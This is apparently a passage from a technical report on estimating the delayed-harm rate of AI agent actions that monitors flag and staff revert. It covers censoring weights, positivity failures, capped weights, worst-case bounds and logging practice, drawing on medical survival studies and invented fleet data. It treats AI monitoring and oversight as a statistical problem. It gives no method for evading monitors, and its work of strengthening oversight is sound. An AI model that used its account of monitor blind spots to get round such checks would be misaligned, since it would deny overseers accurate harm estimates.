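The first four methods agree in the example because the weights exactly match the observed losses, which weights from a regression rarely do. Suppose every weight in the original fleet is 3% too high. In the weighted product-limit method, the error cancels because it is in both the top and bottom of each fraction, so the estimate stays at 2.9%. With fixed weights, the estimate rises to 3.0%. The weighted average with changing weights puts the share of unharmed actions at 97.1% × 1.03, or just over 100%, which implies a negative harm rate. This last method is fragile when harm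 is rare because it calculates a small harm rate by subtracting the large share of unharmed actions from 1.

#### Simulations

Chen and colleagues simulated cases with two recorded characteristics that affected both the time to the event and the time to censoring. They used samples of 100, 500 and 5,000 cases, repeated each simulation 1,000 times, and evaluated the methods at three time points. In the setting with the most censoring, only 27% of the events were observed.

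The table shows the root-mean-square error for samples of 100 in that setting. This measures the typical size of the error, including both bias and random variation. The event had truly occurred in 6.5% of cases by time 1 and in 68% by time 5.

| Method | Error at time 1 (percentage points) | Error at time 5 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaplan–Meier | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| Product-limit, changing weights | 3.3 | 12.4 |
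| Average, changing weights | 9.4 | 23.7 |
| Average or product-limit, fixed weights | 3.4 | 38.6 |
| Product-limit, later events only | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Average, later events only | 57.0 | 41.4 |

The product-limit method with changing weights did best overall. At time 5 its error was the smallest in the table, and its curve never rose or left the range from 0 to 100%. The average with changing weights rose in 9.2% of these samples, which would mean that some harmed cases had become unharmed. At time 1, when events were still fairly rare, this average put the share of unharmed cases above 100% in more than a fifth of the samples.

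The ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate had the smallest error at time 1, because its bias was still under one percentage point and weighting added more random error than the bias it removed. With 5,000 cases, however, the Kaplan–Meier error was 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 for the weighted product-limit method. For the invented fleet, where the bias is 1.5 points and the 95% margin is about 0.6, weighting is clearly worthwhile if the scores capture the relevant risks.

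In a second set of simulations, all follow-up stopped at time 6. The methods that count later events then gave wrong estimates even in large samples. At time 5, 32% of cases were still event-free, but the estimates converged on 9% and 12%.

Weighting would probably perform worse in most real applications than it did here, because Chen and colleagues used the true chances of censoring instead of estimating them, and the two characteristics never changed during follow-up.

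#### Women with HIV

Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to 1,164 women with HIV who did not have AIDS when follow-up began in December 1995. They wanted to know how long the women would have lived without AIDS if none had started HAART, the powerful drug combinations then becoming available. Of these women, 359 developed AIDS or died before starting HAART, and 679 started it. Starting HAART ended a woman's follow-up, just as reverting an action ends follow-up of that action. The weights depended on age, race, history of injecting drugs, and the lowest count of CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) before the study.

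The weighted product-limit curve fell below the ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve, as we would expect if women at greater risk started HAART sooner. By 7.9 years, the average with changing weights had risen to 97.5%. Taken literally, this would mean almost none of the women would have developed AIDS or died, although nearly a third had done so by the end of the study.

Chen and colleagues present this analysis mainly to illustrate the methods. A doctor's decision to start HAART probably depended on how a woman's health had changed since 1995, and the weights did not account for that. The example is therefore good evidence that the choice of method matters, but we can learn little from it about survival without HAART.

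#### Capping large weights

Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights so that a few cases can't dominate the result. Chen and colleagues tried caps at the 99th and 95th percentiles and found that methods with changing weights were generally less sensitive to the capping.

Capping the weights at a percentile can remove the correction when the risky cases are a small minority. In the invented fleet, only 200 of the 9,200 actions left in place (2.2%) have a weight of 5, so the 95th percentile of the weights is 1. A cap there would remove the whole correction and bring the estimate back down to 1.4%. A cap at the 99th percentile would leave the weights unchanged.

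#### Adding predictions for the lost cases

The weighted estimate uses an action's scores only until the company loses the action. Lok and colleagues add a term that also uses predictions of what would have happened to the lost cases. In simulations with 250 patients, ordinary weighting still showed some bias late in follow-up, especially when many patients left for reasons related to their health. With the added term, the estimate had almost no bias and was usually more precise.

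In its ideal form, this method gives a consistent estimate if either the censoring model or the outcome model is correct. Lok and colleagues note that their practical version, which predicts outcomes from baseline characteristics, is consistent only if the censoring models are correct. With only two score bands, the method would give the same 2.9% for the fleet, so it is more useful with detailed scores and a good model of harm.

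### Stabilised weights

A stabilised weight has a second probability in the numerator instead of 1, which makes extreme weights smaller. The simplest choice is the overall probability of remaining in view, regardless of score. For the fleet this is 92%, so the weights become 0.92 for low-score actions and 4.6 for high-score ones.

Xuan and colleagues point out that stabilising the weights does not change the weighted Kaplan–Meier estimate, because everyone at risk has the same numerator, which cancels. The fleet's weighted harms fall to 267 and the weighted number at risk falls to 9,200, so the ratio is still 2.9%. Stabilised weights are easier to check, because they should average about 1. In the HIV and kidney disease study, they averaged 0.998.

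The numerator of the weight can also be the chance of remaining uncensored given the starting characteristics. For the fleet, that would be the chance given the day-1 score, which is already the denominator, so every weight would be 1 and the pooled estimate would return to 1.4%. Analysts who use this numerator have to adjust for the starting characteristics again when they estimate the outcome, for example by calculating a separate rate in each score band and averaging the rates.

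In trial simulations by Xuan and colleagues, stabilised weights reduced standard errors by up to 20%. But they can add bias if the analyst wrongly assumes that a treatment's effect is constant. Xuan and colleagues give a two-month example in which a treatment halves the risk in the first month and does nothing in the second. Half of the untreated patients who are still event-free leave before the second month. Ordinary weights compensate for their absence and give a hazard ratio of 0.65, the same as with complete data. Stabilised weights leave the second month underrepresented and give 0.61, which exaggerates the benefit. A company that summarises the difference between two AI models as one hazard ratio could make the same mistake. It can avoid this by comparing the models' 90-day rates, each estimated from that model's own weighted curve.

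### Bootstrap intervals

Ordinary standard error formulas treat the weighted number of cases as the number observed. For the fleet, they would count the 200 high-score actions as 1,000 and give an interval of 2.6% to 3.2%, as if nobody had reverted anything.

The bootstrap avoids this error. The analyst draws 10,000 actions at random from the original 10,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The draw must include the reverted actions. The analyst then refits the regressions, recalculates the weights and estimates the harm rate again. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimate varies. Xuan and colleagues prefer the bootstrap to a standard alternative, the sandwich formula, which usually ignores uncertainty in the weights.

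They use 200 repetitions, which is usually enough for a standard error. An interval taken directly from the middle 95% of the results would have only five results beyond each end, so a thousand or more repetitions is safer for that. Each draw must take an action's whole history rather than separate days. If single decisions reverted whole deployments, the analyst should draw whole deployments.

The interval of 2.3% to 3.5% accounts only for sampling error. It could easily exclude the true rate if reviewers reverted actions for reasons the scores didn't reflect.

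### Which scores and times to log

To use IPCW, the company needs the score history of every action, including low-score actions that nobody reviewed, as well as the record described earlier for each lost case. It needs both because the regressions compare the lost cases with those that remained.

| Log entry | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Every score and the time the monitor produced it | To reconstruct the history on any given day |
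| Time at which the reviewer or automated rule could see the score | To leave out scores that arrived too late to affect the decision |
| Versions of the monitor and the reversal rule | To avoid treating 0.7 from two versions as the same risk |
| Time of harm and time of its discovery | To put harms, losses and scores in the right order |

Logging dates without times can cause a large error. Suppose staff revert the fleet's 800 actions on the morning of day 1, and 20 of the 40 high-score harms happen that afternoon. If the log holds only dates, the usual convention treats the harms as having happened before the reversals. Those 20 harms then get a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the estimated rate falls from 2.9% to 2.2%.

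The analyst must also keep later information out of earlier rows. If a low-score action causes harm on day 50 and the monitor raises the action's score that evening, a file of end-of-day scores will make the action look suspicious all day. The regression may then predict a high chance of reversal and count the harm several times. Voinot and colleagues use only measurements from the six months before each visit. For agents, each row should likewise contain only scores that were available before that day's review began.

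Some scores will be missing because the monitor was slow or failed. *Time-Varying Environmental and Polygenic Predictors of Substance Use Initiation in Youth* fills in late measurements with the median of the observed values and adds a variable that marks whether the measurement was available. This approach suits monitor scores because reviewers may treat an action without a score differently from one with a middling score.

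When a company upgrades its monitor and rescores old actions, it should keep the original scores, because staff based their decisions on them. It can add the new scores to the regression if the new monitor uses only information that was available at the time. The new scores may capture some risks that reviewers noticed and the old monitor missed.

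## When reweighting by suspicion score fails

Weighting gave 2.9% for the invented fleet because staff had left 200 of the 1,000 high-score actions in place. It also relied on the assumption that staff chose those 200 without knowing anything about their risk beyond the scores. Real logs often fail to meet one of these conditions, but the software still prints an estimate.

### Score ranges with nothing left in place

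If an automated rule reverts every action that scores above a fixed threshold, all 1,000 high-score actions in the invented fleet drop out on day 1. The company can follow only the 9,000 low-score actions, 90 of which cause harm, so the weighted estimate is 1.0%. If the high-score actions carry a 20% risk of harm, the true rate without reversal is 2.9%.

This is a failure of positivity. The common check for a few very large weights would miss it, because every weight here is 1. A better check is to add up the weights of all the actions still in view just after the reversals. They should total about 10,000, the number of actions the fleet started with. When staff left 200 high-score actions in place, the total was 9,000 + 5 × 200 = 10,000. Under the threshold rule it is 9,000, so 1,000 actions are not represented.

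*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural violations of positivity from random ones. The threshold rule causes a structural violation, so a larger fleet would have the same gap. A random violation happens by chance in a small sample. If staff revert 80% of high-score actions at random and a narrow band of those scores contains only ten actions, there is an 11% chance that all ten are reverted. Wider bands or more data will usually solve that problem.

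*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that encountered a structural violation. The benchmark gave four agents 15 medical prediction tasks, including one on survival in NHANES, a US health survey. The data covered adults from the 2011 to 2016 survey cycles, with death records up to 2019, so each person's cycle determined when their follow-up ended. An agent called Autoresearch trained separate models to predict death by each of several times after the examination. It took its censoring weights from a single Kaplan–Meier curve that ignored the cycle. In some cycles, predicted survival fell to between 10% and 30%, which is far too low for a general survey of adults. The agent made the same mistake in two of its three runs on this task.

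The likely explanation is that nobody from the latest cycle had been observed for, say, seven years. Only the people in that cycle who had already died had a known seven-year outcome, so a model given the cycle as an input would learn to predict that everyone in it dies. The same could happen in an earlier example, where a new model version executed 5,000 actions 30 days ago. So far 75 of them have caused harm, and only those 75 have a known 90-day outcome. Better weights can't fix this, because no action from the new version could have reached day 90 yet.

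The agent's main score did not reveal the problem. The benchmark graded survival models on how well they ranked people by risk, and on this task Autoresearch averaged 0.860, compared with 0.835 for a simple baseline. But its average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed rates, was about six times the baseline's. Across all the survival tasks, Zhou and colleagues found censoring errors in 8 of 79 valid submissions, and all eight beat the baseline's score. A company that builds a harm model should therefore compare predicted and observed rates separately for each model version, over the period for which that version has data.

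### Very large weights

If staff leave a few high-score actions in place, positivity holds but the estimate may be very unstable. When only 1 in 50 stays, each remaining action counts 50 times, so one extra harm among them raises the fleet's estimated rate by half a percentage point. Recalculating the rate without each action that caused harm, one at a time, shows whether the result depends on a handful of cases.

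The common remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 3 in the original invented fleet, the 200 high-score actions left in place stand for 600 actions instead of 1,000:

$$\frac{90+3\times 40}{9{,}000+3\times 200}=\frac{210}{9{,}600}=2.2\%.$$

Capping the weights shrinks the 95% margin of error from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.4. But the new interval, 1.8% to 2.6%, excludes the true rate of 2.9%, so capping isn't worthwhile here. In a fleet a tenth of the size, random error would matter more, and the capped and uncapped estimates would both typically be wrong by just under one percentage point. At least with these risks, capping is worthwhile only in even smaller fleets. An analyst who uses a cap should also report the uncapped estimate.

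Some methods choose the cap from the data, so that the bias disappears as the sample grows. Liu and colleagues warn that these methods work only for random violations. Under the threshold rule, there are no large weights to cap.

### Changing the question or adding a model

The simplest response to a missing score range is to restrict the claim. Under the threshold rule, the company can report a rate of 1.0% for the 9,000 actions below the threshold and say that it cannot estimate a rate for the other 1,000 from its log. Worst-case bounds can still give a range for the whole fleet. *Mitigating selection bias in organ allocation models* (Schnellinger, Cantu and colleagues, 2021) restricts its claim in this way in a study of the US waiting list for lung transplants. It excludes patients who almost never receive a transplant, such as people under five feet tall with restrictive lung disease,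 who rarely find a small enough donor lung, and it limits its results to the remaining patients. For the fleet, this restriction leaves out the actions that matter most, since 200 of the 290 harms would come from the 1,000 high-score actions.

Overlap weights restrict the claim more gradually. They emphasize the kinds of case in which reversal was about as likely as not. Each action left in place gets a weight equal to its chance of reversal, which is 0 for the fleet's low-score actions and 0.8 for the high-score ones. The resulting rate of 20% is correct for the actions that staff sometimes revert and sometimes leave, but it is not a rate for the fleet. Overlap weights also give little importance to actions that staff almost always revert. If staff revert half the actions in one score band and 99% in a higher one, an action in the lower band counts about 25 times as much towards the result.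 Under the threshold rule every overlap weight is zero, so there is no estimate.

Suspicion scores that change over time add a further difficulty, because an action's chance of reversal on day 12 depends on what has happened since day 1. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, extend overlap weights to comparisons between two sequences of treatment, without assuming positivity. Each case's weight depends on how likely it would be to follow each sequence, although no case can follow both. McClean and Díaz acknowledge that the result doesn't correspond to any policy anyone could carry out. Their formula can also give zero when there is a real effect, if the two sequences lead to records that don't overlap. The method may help researchers who study how a treatment works, but it poorly suits a company deciding whether to relax its oversight.

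Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts harm. Rytgaard and colleagues favour one called targeted minimum loss-based estimation, which they illustrate with a trial of 9,340 people with diabetes. With this method, the analyst can use flexible machine learning to model both treatment decisions and outcomes and still get valid confidence intervals. They say ordinary weighting does not allow this.

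When a whole score range is missing, however, the outcome model has to extrapolate. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,000 low-score actions score 0.2 and 0.5% of them cause harm, while the other 3,000 score 0.4 and 2% of them cause harm. The rule has reverted all 1,000 actions that score 0.9. If risk rises linearly with the score, about 6% of the reverted actions would have caused harm, and the fleet's rate is 1.5%. If the log-odds of harm rise linearly instead, as in logistic regression, about 40% would have caused harm, and the fleet's rate is 4.9%. Both models fit the low-score actions perfectly, so the estimate depends on which one the analyst chooses.

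Estimating the effect of a milder policy change is often better. Suppose staff reverted 400 of the high-score actions instead of 800. The chance of staying in place would rise from 20% to 60%, so each high-score action left in place would count 0.6/0.2 = 3 times. The estimated number of harms would be 90 + 3 × 40 = 210, the same as in the capped estimate, and the rate would be 210 out of 10,000, or 2.1%. Capping the weights at 3 therefore biases the estimate for ending reversals, but the same weights give an unbiased estimate for halving them if the total is divided by all 10,000 actions. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points in both cases.

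Halving reversals is the kind of milder hypothetical that Rytgaard and colleagues recommend, but this remedy works only if what staff do varies somewhat. If a rule has always reverted every action scoring above 0.8, even raising the threshold to 0.9 would leave in place a kind of action that has always been reverted before. The log can show the likely effect of a lower threshold, because all the actions just below 0.8 remained under observation. To learn about a higher one, the company would have to deliberately leave some actions above 0.8 in place or find cases where an accident of timing did so.

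### Knowledge that reviewers don't record

Suppose reviewers in the invented fleet read the high-score actions and recognised many of the worst ones, so the 800 they reverted carried a 35% risk of harm and the 200 they left carried a 20% risk. Leaving every action in place would have led to 90 + 40 + 280 = 410 harms, a rate of 4.1%. The log is the same as before, so weighting still gives 2.9%, and its interval of 2.3% to 3.5% excludes the true rate.

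Weighting can even make the estimate worse. If staff mostly reverted harmless changes because these were easy to undo, the 800 might have had a risk of only 1%. The true rate would then be 1.4%. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier method gives that figure, but weighting would double it. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a simulation study in genetics, similarly found that the "cure could be worse than the disease" when selection bias was moderate and the model of selection was wrong.

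Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, separate three sources of error that can add up or cancel out. An analyst may estimate the wrong quantity, lack data on something that affects both the loss and the outcome, or use a biased or imprecise estimator. Capping the weights causes the last kind of error, which the analyst can see by changing the cap. The gap between 2.9% and 4.1% comes from missing data on what reviewers knew, and no diagnostic run on the weights would reveal it. A doubly robust estimator wouldn't help either, because its harm model would rely on the same 200 cases for high-score actions.

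The remedy is to record what the reviewers know. Suppose they rate each high-score action "worrying" or "probably fine" before deciding what to do with it, and that their decision is unrelated to risk among actions with the same rating.

| Reviewer's rating (invented data) | High-score actions | Left in place | Harms seen | Weight | Harms represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 550 | 50 | 25 | 11 | 275 |
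| Probably fine | 450 | 150 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | | 320 |

Adding the 90 low-score harms brings the total to 410, which gives the correct rate of 4.1%. Reviewers need to enter the rating before they decide, because afterwards they may choose a rating that justifies their decision.

Better records also make positivity harder to satisfy. The largest weight has risen from 5 to 11, and the 95% interval is now 3.3% to 4.9%. If reviewers had reverted every action they found worrying, the rating would explain their decisions even better, but positivity would fail because no worrying action would be left in place to represent the reverted ones.

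### Scores that change meaning or disappear

When a company updates its monitor, the same score may indicate a different level of risk. In another invented version of the fleet, the company replaces the monitor halfway through. A score above 0.5 counts as high under both monitors, but the new one gives high scores much more readily, and staff revert a smaller share of the actions that receive them.

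| Monitor and score (invented data) | Actions | Left in place | Harms seen | Weight | Harms represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, low | 4,500 | 4,500 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Old, high | 500 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| New, low | 3,500 | 3,500 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| New, high | 1,500 | 1,050 | 84 | 1.43 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,100 | 164 | | 290 |

Separate weights for the two versions give the correct rate of 2.9%. An analyst who ignores the version would give all 1,100 high-score actions left in place a weight of 1.82 and get 2.4%. The update is easy to spot in this example because the number of high scores triples overnight and the harm rate among high-score actions left in place falls from 20% to 8%.

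Transplant researchers have also had to deal with scores that change partway through their data. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* uses US waiting-list data that span a change of severity score on 11 January 2016, and its survival models use the old score before that date and the new one after it. Schnellinger and colleagues left out patients who joined the lung list in 2014 and 2015, partly so that nobody in their test group had been scored under an earlier version of the lung score.

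Some systems overwrite a score after review. Suppose reviewers in the original invented fleet clear the 200 high-score actions they leave in place, and the software resets those scores to low. The log now contains 9,200 low-score actions with 130 harms and 800 high-score actions, all reverted. It looks as if an automatic threshold had reverted every high-score action, and the weighted estimate falls to 1.4%, the same as with no weighting. If staff say they sometimes leave high-score actions in place but the log contains none, overwriting is a likely cause. The company may be able to recreate the original scores by running the old monitor on stored inputs.

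Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, has a similar rule for its liver waiting list. A patient whose score expires without an update gets the lowest possible score, 6 (de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2024, *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*). A recorded 6 can therefore mean either that the patient is in good health or that the update is late.

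Losing the scores of reverted actions would be worse. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that censoring weights require information about the people who left the study, which researchers often don't have. Monitors also miss some kinds of harmful behaviour, and weighting by score cannot correct for losses that depend on a risk the scores don't reflect.

### Waiting lists for organs

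Organ allocation is the closest medical parallel to reversal by suspicion score. A recorded severity score largely determines who gets a transplant, and once patients have had one, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it. This can affect most patients on a waiting list. *Liver Transplantation for T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 75.6% of the 8,567 adults who joined the Italian liver list between 2012 and 2018 received a transplant.

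De Ferrante and colleagues studied 13,274 patients with cirrhosis on the Eurotransplant list. The patients' severity score, MELD, runs from 6 to 40 and depends on three blood tests. Every week from 2007 to 2019, the researchers took the latest score of each patient on the active list and looked at what happened to that patient over the next 90 days.

| MELD score | Died or became too ill for a transplant within 90 days | Received a transplant within 90 days |
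|---|---|---|
| 6–14 | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 15–24 | 9.5% | 18.7% |
| 25–35 | 26.7% | 43.7% |
| 36–40 | 47.4% | 47.8% |

Both columns rise steeply with the score, as reversals and harms do in the fleet. The mortality estimates already accounted for the score at the start of the 90 days, but patients whose scores rose afterwards became more likely both to die and to receive a transplant. IPCW corrects for this by using the later scores. For patients with a MELD score of 30, it raised the estimated chance of dying within 90 days without a transplant from 53.8% to 64.9%. The change was only about two percentage points at a score of 20, and almost nothing at 40, where the estimate was already close to 100%.

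The weights barely changed how the model ranked patients, so a hospital that only wants to know who is sickest could do without them. But Eurotransplant also uses the absolute risks to set priorities for patients whose illness the score doesn't capture well. A delayed-harm rate is an absolute risk too. Absolute risks are harder to check than rankings, and De Ferrante and colleagues say it is unclear how to assess the calibration of a model that predicts what would happen without transplants.

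Schnellinger and colleagues added geography and earlier clinical measurements to the weights for the US lung transplant waiting list. In new patients, the model's ability to predict one-year survival on the list rose from 0.693 to 0.750, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the gain could have been luck (p = 0.083). The new model tended to predict longer survival without a transplant than the existing one did, so better weights don't always raise the estimated risk. Its predictions also matched the observed Kaplan–Meier curves more closely, but this is weak evidence of a better estimate because those curves have the selection problem that the weights are meant to correct. For companies, the more useful lesson is that something outside the suspicion score, such as which team handles an action, may affect both its chance of reversal and its risk.

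Transplant researchers also have an advantage that a company may lack. Donor organs are scarce, so even very sick patients often wait, and two patients with the same score may have different outcomes because a suitable organ arrived for only one of them. In *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, another study of the Eurotransplant liver list, 3,013 of 9,868 patients died before receiving a transplant, which provides evidence about what happens without one. Undoing an agent's action requires no donor, so a company with enough reviewers or an automatic rule can revert every high-score action and have no evidence about what happens when such actions are left in place.

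## Worst-case bounds on the delayed-harm rate

When an automatic rule reverts every high-score action, no high-score actions are left to reweight, but the analyst can still use the log to rule out some harm rates. In the version of the invented fleet with such a rule, 90 of the 10,000 actions caused harm and the rule reverted 1,000. The harm rate without reversal is therefore between 0.9%, if none of the reverted actions would have caused harm, and 10.9%, if all of them would have. These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest rates compatible with the data without assumptions about the censored cases.

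### Deriving the bounds

By day $t$, let $H(t)$ be the share of actions with observed harm and $L(t)$ the share that left follow-up before any harm. The company has watched all the others past day $t$ and knows that they are unharmed. The harm rate is then

$$\Pr(T\le t)=H(t)+L(t)\times\Pr(T\le t\mid\text{lost by day }t).$$

The log gives $H(t)$ and $L(t)$, but the last factor could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

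$$H(t)\;\le\;\Pr(T\le t)\;\le\;H(t)+L(t).$$

Peterson (1976), in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*, derived these bounds for competing causes of failure. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how the economist Charles Manski reached the same kind of bounds in 1989 from a survey problem. He asked how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later, when interviewers can find only some of the people again. The bounds come from assuming that all of the people they can't find have homes, or that none do.

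For the original fleet, with 130 harms and 800 reversals, the bounds on the rate without reversal are the 1.3% and 9.3% found earlier by counting. If the company stops tracking actions once staff revert them, the same two numbers also bound the rate under current oversight, because any of the 800 might have caused harm in spite of the reversal. (Similar reasoning gives bounds on the accuracy of harm forecasts.)

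The bounds are much narrower when few outcomes are missing. *Ignorance and uncertainty regions as inferential tools in a sensitivity analysis* (Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues, 2006) uses HIV tests on 787 blood samples from pregnant women in Kenya. Of these, 52 were positive, 699 were negative and 36 had no usable result. The share of positive samples must therefore be between 6.6% and 11.2%.

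### Why the width equals the share censored

Each lost action adds one possible harm to the upper bound and nothing to the lower bound, so the bounds differ by exactly $L(t)$, regardless of fleet size. Molinari points out that only a different and better kind of data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes, can narrow them.

Tracing users is one way to get such data. In the extended fleet, the company saw 121 harms and could not follow up 900 abandoned actions. If reversal fully prevents harm, the bounds on the rate under current oversight are 1.2% and 10.2%. If the company tried to trace a random 150 of the 900 users, reached 120 and found 6 harms, the total among the 150 would be between 6 and 36, depending on the 30 who didn't reply. Each sampled action represents six of the 900, so the bounds would narrow to 1.6% and 3.4%, before allowing for sampling error.

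Early deletion of logs, by contrast, makes the bounds much wider. In the deletion example, the company sees 110 harms by day 30 and 120 more among flagged actions by day 90, but loses track of 8,970 unflagged actions on day 30. The bounds on the 90-day rate are therefore 2.3% and 92.0%, which are nearly useless.

The upper bound falls to 14.0% if we assume that unflagged actions were no more dangerous than flagged ones after the first 30 days. This is a reasonable assumption because unflagged actions caused harm far less often during those 30 days (0.3% compared with 8%). The Kaplan–Meier method also gave 14.0% for these data, which was badly wrong as an estimate but is correct as an upper limit under this assumption.

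The bounds for different days are not independent. Suppose 50 of the original fleet's 130 harms occurred by day 30. The bounds are then 0.5% to 8.5% on day 30 and 1.3% to 9.3% on day 90. A curve through 8.5% on day 30 and 8.6% on day 90 stays within both ranges but is impossible, because the company saw 80 harms between those days and the curve must rise by at least 0.8 points. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, credits this condition to Crowder. An analyst who wants the share of actions that cause harm between days 31 and 90 should bound it directly, at 0.8% to 8.8%, because subtracting one pair of bounds from the other would allow a negative share.

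### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Molinari recommends starting with the bounds from the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the result. Readers who reject an assumption can then see the result without it.

| Assumption about the reverted actions (invented data) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| At least as dangerous as unreverted actions with the same score | 2.9% | 9.3% |
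| At most half would have caused harm | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Both | 2.9% | 5.3% |

The assumption in the second row means that at least 20% of the 800 actions, or 160, would have caused harm. It is weaker than the assumption behind IPCW, which sets the risk at exactly 20%. The best support for it would come from ratings that reviewers enter before they decide whether to revert an action. In the earlier example, staff reverted 91% of the high-score actions rated "worrying" and 67% of those rated "probably fine". Among the actions left in place, the worrying ones caused harm far more often, so reviewers were removing the more dangerous actions. The assumption would be doubtful if staff mostly reverted duplicates or actions that were easy to undo.

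The 5.3% upper bound assumes that at most 400 of the 800 reverted actions, or 50%, would have caused harm. The five-day monitor outage supports this assumption, since the 95% interval for the risk of reverted actions ran from 11% to 43%. The outage does not establish the 2.9% lower bound, which assumes a risk of at least 20%, because the interval extends below that. Replays could also support an upper bound. In the earlier replay example, 60 of 100 reverted actions left a dangerous condition behind, such as an open port. If the other 40 could not have caused harm, the risk is at most about 60% and the upper bound is 6.1%, even if nobody knows how often an open port leads to a break-in.

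Some assumptions narrow the range to a single number but are more plausible for machines than for agents. Lindqvist discusses maintenance crews who service a component before it fails, which hides when it would have failed. If the chance that the crew services it first doesn't depend on when it would have failed, the observed failures are enough to determine the whole distribution of failure times. Applied to all the fleet's actions, including those that never cause harm, this assumption gives a delayed-harm rate of 1.4%. But it requires staff to revert harmful and harmless actions equally often. If the true rate is 2.9%, they reverted 55% of the harmful actions and 7% of the harmless ones.

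Assuming a shape for the curve can also narrow the bounds. Suppose that in another invented fleet, actions in place cause harm at a constant rate of 1 per 1,000 a day and staff revert 4 per 1,000 a day. The worst-case bounds on the 90-day harm rate are 7.2% and 36.2%. If the hazard would also be constant without reversals, a result that Lindqvist adapts from Bedford and Meilijson puts it between 1 and 5 per 1,000 a day, which raises the lower bound to 8.6%. Assuming independence also gives 8.6%, so the independence estimate, which might look neutral, is the most optimistic one possible in this case.

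Molinari cites Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing a model because it yields a definite answer. The warning also applies to bounds, so a company shouldn't adopt the 50% limit just because it needs a rate below 6%.

### Limiting the hazard after censoring

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, proposed a more gradual way to narrow the bounds. Let $\rho$ be the hazard of a case that has left follow-up divided by the hazard, at the same time, of a case still under observation. If $\rho$ is 1 throughout, their estimate is the Kaplan–Meier curve. Peterson's bounds correspond to $\rho = 0$, where lost cases never have the event, and $\rho = \infty$, where they have it immediately. The analyst chooses a plausible range for $\rho$ between these extremes.

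Their example uses 167 men from a prostate cancer study, of whom 113 died of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or blood clots in the lung. They estimated what share would have died of a heart attack by 51 months if the other two causes had not existed. Peterson's bounds on this share are 57% and 83%. Restricting $\rho$ to between ½ and 2 narrows the range to 64–74%.

In the fleet, all the reversals happened on day 1. If $\rho$ is constant, the share of reverted actions that would have caused harm is approximately

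$$q=1-(1-p)^{\rho},$$

where $p$ is the share of comparable actions left in place that caused harm. The choice of comparison makes a large difference.

| Range for $\rho$ (invented data) | Compared with all actions left in place | Compared with high-score actions left in place |
|---|---|---|
| ½ to 2 | 1.4% to 1.5% | 2.1% to 4.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.4% to 1.6% | 2.9% to 5.2% |
| 0 to infinity | 1.3% to 9.3% | 1.3% to 9.3% |

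The narrow ranges in the middle column are misleading. As with the odds ratios earlier, a $\rho$ of 2 looks moderate but is far too low when the comparison ignores the score. A risk of 20% would need a $\rho$ of about 16. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the recorded risk factors of lost and remaining cases before choosing a range, which would reveal this problem.

They also found that the ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve was noticeably wrong only when heavy censoring coincided with strong dependence. In one of their calculations, 67% of cases were censored and the groups with the highest death rates also left fastest. The curve showed 48% survival when the true figure was 40%. The fleet's error of 1.5 percentage points is small compared with that 8-point error, but it is about half the 2.9% rate the company would be trying to estimate.

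### Limiting survival after dropout

In their 2025 work on clinical trials, Wang and colleagues bound a different quantity, the average survival time. It has no upper limit unless the analyst supplies one, since a patient who drops out might live for decades. Their lower bound treats each dropout as dying on the day of leaving. For the upper bound, the analyst specifies $\gamma$, the longest average survival after dropout that seems plausible. The distance between the bounds is $\gamma$ multiplied by the share of patients censored. In some lung cancer trials, patients typically live no more than two to five months after leaving, so Wang and colleagues suggest a $\gamma$ of 3 months. If nothing is known about survival after dropout, the analyst can use the maximum possible lifespan as $\gamma$.

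Estimating these bounds for particular kinds of patient takes several models, and errors in the models carry over to the bounds. Wang and colleagues add a second stage that corrects for these errors. They tested it on more than 60 simulated datasets for which they could calculate the correct bounds, with 20%, 40% or 60% of cases censored. The average error was 1.43 times smaller than with the simpler method of plugging the models' predictions into the formulas. The simpler method also often gave bounds that were too narrow, which is more dangerous than giving bounds that are too wide.

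These experiments test how well the method calculates the bounds for a given $\gamma$, not whether doctors can choose $\gamma$ well. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to the ADJUVANT lung cancer trial and concluded that it can identify groups of patients who benefit from treatment, but in a real trial nobody knows which groups truly benefit.

For agents, an upper limit on the average time that actions stay harmless raises the lower bound on harm. Suppose engineers believe that the 800 reverted actions would have stayed harmless for an average of at most 60 of the remaining 89 days. An action that never causes harm contributes all 89 days to that average, so at least 261 of the 800 must have been harmful, and the rate without reversal is at least 3.9%. But it is hard to see how the engineers would know this limit. Doctors can use records of how long similar patients lived, while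 most agent actions never cause harm. A direct limit on the share of harmful actions is easier to justify.

### Adding sampling error

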